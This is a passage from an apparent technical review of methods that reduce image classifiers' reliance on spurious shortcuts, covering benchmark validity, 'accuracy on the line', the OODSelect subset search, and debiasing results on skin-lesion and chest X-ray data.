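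| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean of the column | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 35.8% |

All five methods beat ERM on average. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) had the highest score on six of the nine datasets and was the only method that helped much on the hair-colour task. Its lead over RR-ClArC was smaller in worst-group accuracy, about three points. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left the mean group accuracy unchanged and lowered the worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated images but could not find the reason.

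There are reasons to be cautious about CFKD's lead. Bender helped devise the method in 2023 and Delzer co-wrote a later paper on it, so the comparison is not an independent test of CFKD. The teacher that judged the generated images was a network trained on a balanced version of the data. It stood in for a human expert, but it gave CFKD information that no other method received.

The design put DFR and group DRO at a disadvantage too. DFR's inventors recommend fitting the last layer to held-out images. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender instead reused training images, only 32 of them on every dataset except Follicles. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so DFR could learn little from them. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. Group DRO normally trains a network from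 the start, but here it was used to correct a network whose training loss was often already close to zero.

#### Inferred group labels

Delzer and Bender then repeated the comparison with groups inferred by SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and automatic clustering almost never worked, so a person had to mark the clusters by hand. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one minority group, and only 20% of them belonged there. On Camelyon17, it sometimes grouped images by a black bar that appeared in only one class. The table averages the mean group accuracy over the five datasets.

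| Method | True group labels | Inferred group labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

ERM averaged 63.7% on these datasets and CFKD 85.0%. Most of the benefit therefore remained on average, but some individual results changed a lot. RR-ClArC improved from 79.6% to 86.8% on symmetric Squares, where the inferred labels were almost perfect, but fell from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, below the uncorrected network.

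Some of these swings probably come from model selection. Delzer and Bender chose the settings for every method except CFKD by mean group accuracy on the validation set, where a single image in a two-image group changes that mean by 12.5 points. Of the 20 RR-ClArC models with the best validation scores on symmetric Smiling with inferred labels, the top model got 57.0% on the test data, while the twelfth did about as well as the best model with true labels. Even on Follicles, which has more minority images, P-ClArC scored 76.6% with the chosen settings and true labels, but would have scored 81.1% with a different way of computing the concept direction.

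Methods with many settings are affected most, because a larger search is more likely to pick a model that scored well by luck. Delzer and Bender suggest that group DRO gave steadier results partly because they had to tune only its weight penalty. For CFKD, they mostly kept the default settings and decided when to stop training by how often the teacher accepted the generated images, so its score did not depend on two validation images.

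## Do the benchmarks test what they are meant to test?

A debiasing method that does well on one benchmark can do badly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for SubpopBench. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Across all the methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated, and even those on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly positively correlated.

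A likely reason for this is that Waterbirds and NICO++ pose different problems. The background strongly predicts the label in Waterbirds, whereas in NICO++ the association is weak and the training data lack some combinations of background and label altogether. Waterbirds is easier, but not too easy to separate the methods. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but the standard deviation across methods was about the same, at 6.2 and 5.8 points.

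### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for debiasing methods should meet three requirements:

- *ERM failure*: a model trained with ERM does much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
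- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark agrees with others that pose a similar problem, and agrees less with those that pose a different one.

Testing convergent validity requires a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. The strength of the association between attribute and label isn't a sufficient measure, because a model's reliance on a shortcut also depends on how easy the attribute is to learn and how hard the label is to learn. If noise covered every background in Waterbirds, for example, the recorded background would still correlate with the type of bird, but no network could use it.

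Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained networks. M_ERM is trained with ERM, and M_RW is the same kind of network trained with reweighting, which discourages it from using the shortcut. If X and Y are the test images and labels of the worst group, then

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

where P(Y | X, M) is the probability that model M gives to the correct labels. For a single image, a K of 1.32 would mean that the reweighted network gives the correct label 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM network does, for instance 75% against 20%. A K near zero means that reweighting makes little difference, and a negative K means that it makes the worst group worse.

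K gave the expected results in several checks. It rose when the researchers strengthened the association in Waterbirds or CelebA and when they added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds they made with urban and rural scenes, had the same K as the original. Replacing reweighting with group DRO gave almost the same values. But K needs accurate group labels, and it became less informative as the researchers introduced more label errors.

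The convergent validity score measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in K grows. A value of 0.41 means that the correlation between the methods' scores on two benchmarks falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM's group accuracies | Spread of the methods' scores | Convergent validity | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
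| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | All |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | All |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | All |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | All |
| CivilComments (text) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | All |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | All |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | All |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | None |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | First two |
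| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | First two |

Bell and colleagues also treat NICO++, with a K of −0.47, as valid. They built Animals vs. Plants to check the procedure. Its spurious attribute is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a network can hardly detect, so the dataset should fail, and it does. However, deciding which datasets pass is partly a judgement. MetaShift passes, although its convergent validity is 0.15 and it barely separates the methods.

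SubpopBench has no background labels for ImageNet-9, so it uses the nine classes as the groups. Reweighting then only balances the classes, and K doesn't measure how the network uses backgrounds. In this form, the dataset is a poor test of debiasing methods, but it can still show that a classifier relies on backgrounds. The result for ImageNet-9 therefore doesn't count against Xiao and colleagues' experiments with composites.

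The test of convergent validity is also partly circular. Two benchmarks have a similar K if reweighting helps about equally on both, and several of the compared methods are forms of reweighting. Some agreement between benchmarks with similar K therefore follows from the definition of K.

### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer choosing a method for a new dataset compute K for it, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. One was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by region.

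The table compares the worst-group accuracies of this rule and two simpler ones. Group DRO had the best average over all the benchmarks. Resampling, which draws images from every group equally often, had the best average over the valid benchmarks.

| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Group DRO | Resampling | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
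| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | Coloured MNIST | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| Mean | | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

Bell and colleagues report that choosing a method by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. On one of the five, NICO++, this rule selected resampling and so tied with it. The other four wins were by about one point or less, while on MetaShift the rule did 7.7 points worse than resampling. On average, always using resampling would have done slightly better.

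The rule may work better with more benchmarks to choose from. The closest benchmark to MetaShift (K = 0.18) is Coloured MNIST (K = 0.80), so the two are not very similar. For now, the more useful result is that reweighting, resampling and group DRO were among the few methods that did consistently well across the benchmarks.

Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, however well it scores, because its gender labels are an annotator's binary judgement of each face and could reinforce harmful views about gender.

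### Are the shortcuts in benchmarks realistic?

Benchmarks that agree with each other could still all be unrealistic in the same way. In Waterbirds and CelebA, networks learn the shortcut very early in training. JTT and similar methods depend on this because they look for minority images among the mistakes a network makes early in training.

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, built the SpuCoSun dataset to find out what happens when networks learn the shortcut later in training. The task is to classify scenes as recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure, and the shortcut is an object that an image generator added to the scene. For example, 98.5% of recreational scenes contain sports equipment. The equipment is always a golf ball in the fast version of the dataset, but can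 be a basketball, golf ball or tennis ball in the slow version. This variety makes the shortcut harder to learn, though networks still learn it before they learn the scenes.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. SPARE is another method that infers groups early in training, and PDE is another that uses group labels in training.

| Method | Source of the group labels | Slow shortcut | Fast shortcut |
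|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| JTT | Inferred | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| SPARE | Inferred | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| EIIL | Inferred | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation images | 68.7% | 66.0% |
| DFR | Validation images | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Group balancing | Training images | 69.9% | 64.4% |
| Group DRO | Training images | 65.5% | 64.7% |
| PDE | Training images | 67.6% | 66.0% |

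The three methods that infer groups averaged 64.7% with the fast shortcut, about the same as the three with true training labels (65.0%). With the slow shortcut, the gap widened to 61.3% against 67.7%. The slow shortcut harmed ERM less but was harder for JTT and SPARE to correct. Joshi and colleagues found that these methods put more of the minority images in the majority groups when the shortcut was slow. Early in training, the network had already begun to use the scene itself, so it made fewer of the mistakes that identify minority images. EIIL was an exception and did no worse with the slow shortcut.

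Joshi and colleagues also argue that standard benchmarks have too few groups. Averaged over the methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have four groups. It was nearly 10 points on two datasets with eight groups and 18 points on SpuCoSun, which has 16. As they acknowledge, the datasets differ in other ways too. The lowest of 16 scores also tends to be lower than the lowest of four by chance alone, but this effect is too small to explain most of the gap on SpuCoSun. With SpuCoSun's roughly 250 test images per group, a model with a true accuracy of 70% in every group would have a measured worst-group accuracy averaging about 65% with 16 groups and 67% with four.

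#### How common and how strong are real biases?

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, object that benchmarks contain far more bias than real data. They measure two things. The magnitude of the bias for one value a of the spurious attribute is the difference between the overall distribution of labels and the distribution among images with that value:

ρ(a) = Σ_y P(y) ln [ P(y) / P(y | a) ]

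The prevalence is the share of images that have any value whose magnitude is above a chosen threshold.

In the cows and camels example, half the images show each animal, and 95% of each animal's images have its usual background. The magnitude is 0.83 for both grass and sand. Every image has one background or the other, so the prevalence is 1. In a second case, the background is uninformative, but 4% of the images show a farm gate, and 90% of those are of cows. The magnitude is 0.51 for images with a gate and less than 0.001 for images without one, because the mix of animals in the images without a gate is almost the same as the overall mix. The prevalence is therefore only 0.04.

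Kuang and colleagues think real biases are usually more like the gate. With a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 0.08 for gender and skateboards in the COCO photographs, and 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS, a table of predictions about whether offenders will reoffend. It was 1 in the benchmarks they examined. They also prove that when the label and the attribute each have two values, both attribute values can be strongly biased only if the attribute is about as common as the label it goes with.

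A shortcut's prevalence matters most for debiasing methods that don't use group labels. Kuang and colleagues report that these methods fail when prevalence is low, because they use the mistakes of a deliberately biased model to find exceptions to the shortcut. If a shortcut affects only 4% of images, most of those mistakes will have other causes.

COCO and COMPAS are only two datasets, though, and COMPAS contains no images, so they are little evidence about real data in general. Medical shortcuts can be much more prevalent, since every X-ray comes from some hospital and some scanner. In the most skewed version of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data, 9.9% of NIH patients and 0.1% of Mount Sinai patients had the disease. For these data, Kuang and colleagues' formula gives a magnitude of 0.15 for Mount Sinai and 0.02 for the NIH. With the same threshold, the prevalence is 0.5, which is well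 above that of COCO and COMPAS but half that of the benchmarks.

*Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the group labels in standard benchmarks miss some of the spurious correlations in the data, so a second shortcut, like those in UrbanCars, could go unnoticed.

### Accuracy on the line

A more basic challenge is that shortcuts may seldom matter outside benchmarks designed around them. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy of many models on datasets including variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, and the camera-trap pictures in iWildCam. Accuracy usually fell under the shift, but models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

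The relationship is close to a straight line on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy on the line holds if there is a positive number a and a small number ε such that, for every model,

| Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) − a Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) | ≤ ε

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the probit scale.

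If models gained in-distribution accuracy by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere, the line relating out-of-distribution accuracy to in-distribution accuracy should slope downwards. In the cows and camels example, the background classifier is more accurate than the animal classifier on images like the training data, but far less accurate when the association between animal and background reverses. Researchers rarely saw models' rankings reverse like this in real data, so many concluded that harmful shortcuts were rare. Their rarity would also explain why no method clearly beat ERM in DomainBed.

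#### Exceptions

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed these inverse correlations because of how they chose their models. Their main example is Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. They took ten networks, identical except for the random seed used in pretraining, and retrained each network's last layer for 1 to 10 passes through the data. They repeated this with ten further seeds, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed the layers in each set to use different features.

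For nearly every pretrained network, the retrained layers that were more accurate at the training hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. This pattern was much clearer with the extra penalty, which produced models with a wider range of accuracies. The pattern disappeared when the researchers plotted only the ERM models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph, because differences between the networks obscured the trade-off within each one.

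Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result is less surprising because they used worst-group accuracy as the out-of-distribution score. It means that the stage of training with the best average accuracy did not have the best worst-group accuracy. Camelyon17 is stronger evidence against the general rule because its shift comes from a real change of hospital.

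### What a shift must do to expose a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) interpret accuracy on the line differently in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most of these datasets can't show whether a model relies on shortcuts, because the shift doesn't change the spurious correlations in a way that hurts models that use them. They call such a benchmark misspecified.

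An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), gives the condition in brief. The spurious correlation must either reverse in the shifted data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

An invented example shows why a small change is not enough. Suppose one classifier uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time, while another also uses the background and is right 98% of the time when the background matches the animal and 60% of the time when it does not.

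| Share of images with a matching background | Uses the animal only | Also uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 90.0% | 96.1% |
| 85% | 90.0% | 92.3% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| 5% | 90.0% | 61.9% |

If the share of matching backgrounds falls from 95% to 85%, the second classifier loses almost four points because of its shortcut but is still the better of the two. A benchmark with this shift would show accuracy on the line and reward the use of the background. The ranking changes only when the share falls below 79%.

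Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that when a shift meets their condition for a well-specified benchmark, it removes "accuracy on the line", the strong positive correlation between models' accuracy on the training distribution and on the shifted one. Such a correlation is therefore a warning that a benchmark is misspecified. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the researchers checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and that many of the image datasets failed. Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap pictures, is typical. The correlation between accuracy at its training locations and accuracy at a new one is 0.89.

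Coloured MNIST meets the condition by design, because its test images reverse the association between colour and label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods had high accuracy where colour agreed with the label and poor accuracy where the association reversed. When the researchers added another set of images in which colour mostly disagreed with the label, the gap between the worst set and the typical one became much smaller. The many-to-many tasks in Spawrious should also meet the condition, because they swap backgrounds.

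Few datasets of unaltered images qualify. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without anyone designing the change.

A benchmark can lack accuracy on the line without being well specified. Sanyal and colleagues found that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and a shift so severe that every model fails would remove it. Choosing benchmarks because they lack accuracy on the line would also exaggerate how often a developer needs a debiasing method, since these are the datasets where ordinary training is most likely to do badly.

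The two sides are partly answering different questions. If a hospital's patients resemble those in a misspecified benchmark, it is sensible to choose the model with the highest score there, even if that model uses a shortcut. But that score is not evidence that the model will still work where the correlation changes.

### Failures hidden in the average

Accuracy on the line could also hold on average while failing for many of the images in the same test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such images. It works as follows:

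1. Train a large number of varied models on the same training data, and measure the in-distribution accuracy of each.
2. Record which of the shifted images each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and give each shifted image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise corr(A_in, A_out(s)) + λ (S − Σ s_j)².
5. Measure the correlation for the selected images with models that played no part in the selection.

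Here A_in lists the models' in-distribution accuracies, and A_out(s) lists their accuracies on the weighted shifted images, both on the probit scale. The first term makes the correlation as negative as possible, and the second, whose strength is λ, keeps the sum of the weights close to S.

The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs.

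| Dataset | Models | Shifted images | Largest subset | Share of the shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (text) | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
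| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

All of these datasets show accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one, when accuracy is averaged over all the shifted images. In Terra Incognita, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.89 for the whole set but −0.77 for a subset of 1,000 images. The subset included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the other images tended to show animals in daylight at the centre of the frame. In PACS, where the shift is from other styles to sketches, only small subsets had a negative correlation.

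The most striking result is for chest X-rays, where the task was to tell images with any abnormal finding from those with none. The training images came from four collections, including CheXpert, and the shifted images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation was 0.86 over all the shifted images but −0.60 over the selected 55,000. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the membrane around the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart).

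The share of X-rays with no finding was nearly the same in the selected images (39%) and the full set (38%), so a difference in the labels doesn't explain this result. But the category "Pleural Other" made up 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The patients' sex and race and the presence of support devices, such as tubes, also differed significantly. These differences could help locate a shortcut, but they don't identify one.

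#### Does searching for a negative correlation prove anything?

A search for images on which better models do worse will nearly always find some. Suppose two models have accuracies of 90% and 80% and make independent errors. The weaker model will be right and the stronger one wrong on 8% of the images (0.8 × 0.1), which in Terra Incognita would be about 490 pictures. Accuracy on those pictures would be perfectly negatively correlated with overall accuracy, but this would not be evidence about shortcuts.

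Using separate models for selection and testing largely answers this objection. If the weaker models did better on an image only by luck, there would be no reason to expect other weak models to do better on it too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also used different families of networks for the two steps, for instance by selecting images with ResNets and testing vision transformers on them. With this separation, the correlation on the chest X-rays was weaker but still negative.

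Other controls address more specific explanations:

- Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation, so taking a smaller sample does not produce the effect.
- The images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain it.
- Rank correlations, which a few extreme models can't distort, gave similar results.
- Subsets of different sizes, each selected from scratch, overlapped more than chance would predict.
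- Selecting the images that looked least like the training data, as measured by CLIP, did not reproduce the negative correlations.

Together, these controls are good evidence that the subsets reflect something systematic in what the models learned, but they do not show how many images are affected. An image that every model classifies correctly adds the same amount to every model's accuracy, so it barely changes the correlation. If better models did worse on 100 images, adding 900 images that all models got right would produce a subset ten times as large with almost the same correlation. The share of chest X-ray patients for whom a better model is worse could therefore be much smaller than 77%.

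The controls also do not fully rule out wrong labels as an explanation. If an X-ray is mislabeled, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong, which would also produce a negative correlation. The test on the images that models misclassify most often only partly addresses this, because almost every model fails on those images, leaving little variation to correlate.

A further experiment offers some evidence against this explanation. The researchers tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text, without training them on these datasets. On the selected images, their correlations were strongly positive, ranging from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17, and reaching 0.94 on the chest X-rays. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against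 taking this result as evidence of robustness, since both sets of images may be equally new to these models, or equally familiar from their training data.

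## Do debiasing methods work in medical imaging?

Debiasing methods can greatly reduce a classifier's reliance on a medical shortcut when developers know the shortcut and have labels for it. There is much less evidence that they make a classifier more accurate at a new hospital, where many things change at once and not all of them are known. Most of the favourable results come from experiments in which researchers created one strong association and then tried to undo its effect.

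### Seven artefacts in skin images

*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) followed up a worrying result from the same group. Networks still detected malignant lesions with an AUC of 0.711 when a black box hid the lesion and covered at least 70% of the image, compared with 0.863 for whole images. When the researchers also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image, the AUC fell to 0.598, so much of the remaining information had been in the background.

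To find out what the networks were relying on, Bissoto and colleagues searched by hand for seven artefacts in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The artefacts were dark corners, hair, rulers, ink, patches, and the borders and bubbles of the gel that doctors put on the skin. Networks could detect each artefact in ISIC images with an AUC of at least 0.85, but none correlated strongly with malignancy. Networks might combine many weak clues, but the researchers think it more likely that they use features that are hard for people to see, such as small differences in equipment. If so, developers can't label those features.

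To test debiasing, the researchers built "trap sets", in which the artefacts correlate strongly with malignancy in the training images and the correlations reverse in the test images. They tried Learning Not to Learn (LNTL), a form of adversarial training with one adversary for each artefact, and, separately, replaced the background with the average image. The table gives the AUC of a ResNet-18. The Atlas has both dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument, and ordinary clinical photographs.

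| Method | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 | Not tested |
| LNTL | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

LNTL raised the AUC on the trap test only to about chance. Replacing the background raised it further but lowered the AUC on the Atlas, and it can't remove hair, bubbles or rulers that lie across the lesion. In a comparison using larger networks, the AUC on clinical photographs was 0.634 for an Inception-v4 without LNTL and 0.701 for a ResNet-152 with it, so the change of network may explain part of the gain. Deeper adversaries didn't improve the results, and neither did a larger training set of 25,331 images with artefact labels predicted by a network.

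This is good evidence that one adversarial method failed on a small dataset. It is weaker evidence about debiasing in general, because Bissoto and colleagues did not try reweighting or group DRO. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues later brought artefacts into domain generalisation in *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) and moved the correction to test time in *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (2023).

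A similar approach did better with skin tone. The ISIC archive has no skin tone labels, so *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) estimated them with an algorithm and used these noisy labels to train debiasing heads, extra classifiers that discourage the network from encoding skin tone. One of these heads improved performance on the Atlas clinical photographs by 14.8% over the baseline. The Atlas seems to include more people with darker skin than ISIC does, so the gain could come from the network relying less on skin tone. But the photographs also differ from ISIC images in other ways. LNTL helped on these photographs too when it targeted quite different attributes, so part of the gain may come from a more general effect of this kind of training.

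### When only the hospital is known

Developers who pool images from several hospitals usually know which hospital each image came from, even if they know nothing about the shortcuts. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, tested whether this information is enough for debiasing. They trained networks on two American chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and tested them on a Spanish one, PadChest. They compared ERM with seven other methods, trying ten random settings of each and repeating the search five times. They chose among the settings using validation images either from the training hospitals or from the NIH collection, which was not used for training.

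The table gives the AUC on PadChest for ERM and three of the other methods. CORAL is designed to give the features the same averages and covariances at every hospital. The last column is for an ordinary network trained on PadChest itself.

| Task and validation images | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL | ERM trained on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight findings, training hospitals | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.855 | 0.894 |
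| Eight findings, NIH | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia, training hospitals | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.841 |
| Pneumonia, NIH | 0.697 | 0.730 | 0.693 | 0.735 | 0.841 |

No method beat ERM consistently. CORAL's lead of about four points on pneumonia is smaller than the variation between repeated ERM runs. Two methods missing from the table did 6 to 12 points worse than ERM when the validation images came from the training hospitals. Zhang and colleagues point out that a hospital can often train a network on its own images instead. Doing so worked much better than any of the methods in these tests, although such a network would learn that hospital's own shortcuts.

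The researchers then made patient sex a shortcut by discarding some of the images. In the resulting data, 20% of men and 2% of women in MIMIC-CXR had pneumonia, compared with 10% and 3% in CheXpert and 5% of both sexes in PadChest. With validation images from the training hospitals, ERM's AUC on PadChest fell to 0.640, and the best other method reached 0.653. VREx, which penalises differences in loss between hospitals, also scored 0.640. With validation images from NIH, VREx scored 0.682 and ERM scored 0.624, so VREx's gain depended on which validation images the researchers used to choose the model.

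Larger gains appeared only in an experiment on predicting in-hospital death from intensive-care records, which contain no images. Zhang and colleagues gave the network an extra input, a copy of the label with some errors. The error rate varied between three training regions and was 90% in the test region, so a network that relied on the copy would usually be wrong.

| Errors in the copied label, by training region | ERM | Best other method |
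|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10% and 20% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 20%, 30% and 40% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 40%, 50% and 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

Even the largest gain left the AUC below chance, while ERM without the copied label reached 0.879. The choice of validation data mattered more than the choice of method. Selecting models on patients for whom the copied label was wrong half the time raised ERM's AUC in the first row from 0.305 to 0.678.

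*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about fairness, meaning equal performance for different groups of patients. It compared eleven algorithms on several kinds of medical image and found that debiasing did not make the results significantly fairer than ERM, whether or not the test data resembled the training data. The rule for model selection did have a significant effect.

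Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that correcting demographic shortcuts can narrow the gaps between patient groups on data like the training data. But the models that were fairest on such data were often not the fairest in new settings. Models whose features encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer there.

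### One known shortcut with labels

Results are much better when the method has a label for the shortcut itself. Müller and Berens tested rebalancing, adversarial training and latent splitting on three tasks, each with one known shortcut:

- telling the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with the thickness of the writing as the shortcut
- detecting pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, on CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut
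- detecting drusen, which are deposits under the retina, on eye scans, with a faint filter that the researchers applied to the images as the shortcut

The training images were selected so that the shortcut matched the label in 95% of them. Rebalancing meant repeating images from the rare groups. The table gives the AUC on test images in which the association between shortcut and label either disappears or reverses.

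| Method | Digits, reversed | X-rays, no association | X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
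| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Rebalancing raised the AUC from below chance to 0.84 on X-rays with the association reversed. Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation, but the combination scored only one point higher on the X-rays, well within the variation between runs. Their evidence for the combination comes mainly from the eye scans, where the shortcut was artificial. Mutual information did about as well without rebalancing, but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with three minutes for the combination.

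Models with similar AUCs can have features that contain different information. A simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the part of the features meant for diagnosis with 85% accuracy after ERM, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combination, where chance is 50%. Encoding less about sex could be an advantage at another hospital if models that encode less about patients' demographics do better in new settings, but Müller and Berens did not test their networks at one.

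Their gains also depended on a strong association. On the digits, no method clearly improved on ERM until the association reached about 85%, and on the eye scans the threshold was about 90%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Müller and Berens defend the 95% association in the main tests by citing the COVID-19 collections. Those collections are a fair example of how strong a real association can be, but they contained several shortcuts at once. As Müller and Berens acknowledge, a network that can no longer use one shortcut may start using another, which happened on UrbanCars.

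### Learning from a small clean dataset

If labelling every image is too expensive, developers might still be able to check a few hundred. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, train a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut, then use it to guide a "student" that trains on the rest. Small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers of both networks predict the diagnosis at each depth. The student's loss is

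L = L_label + Σᵢ D(pᵢ, qᵢ)

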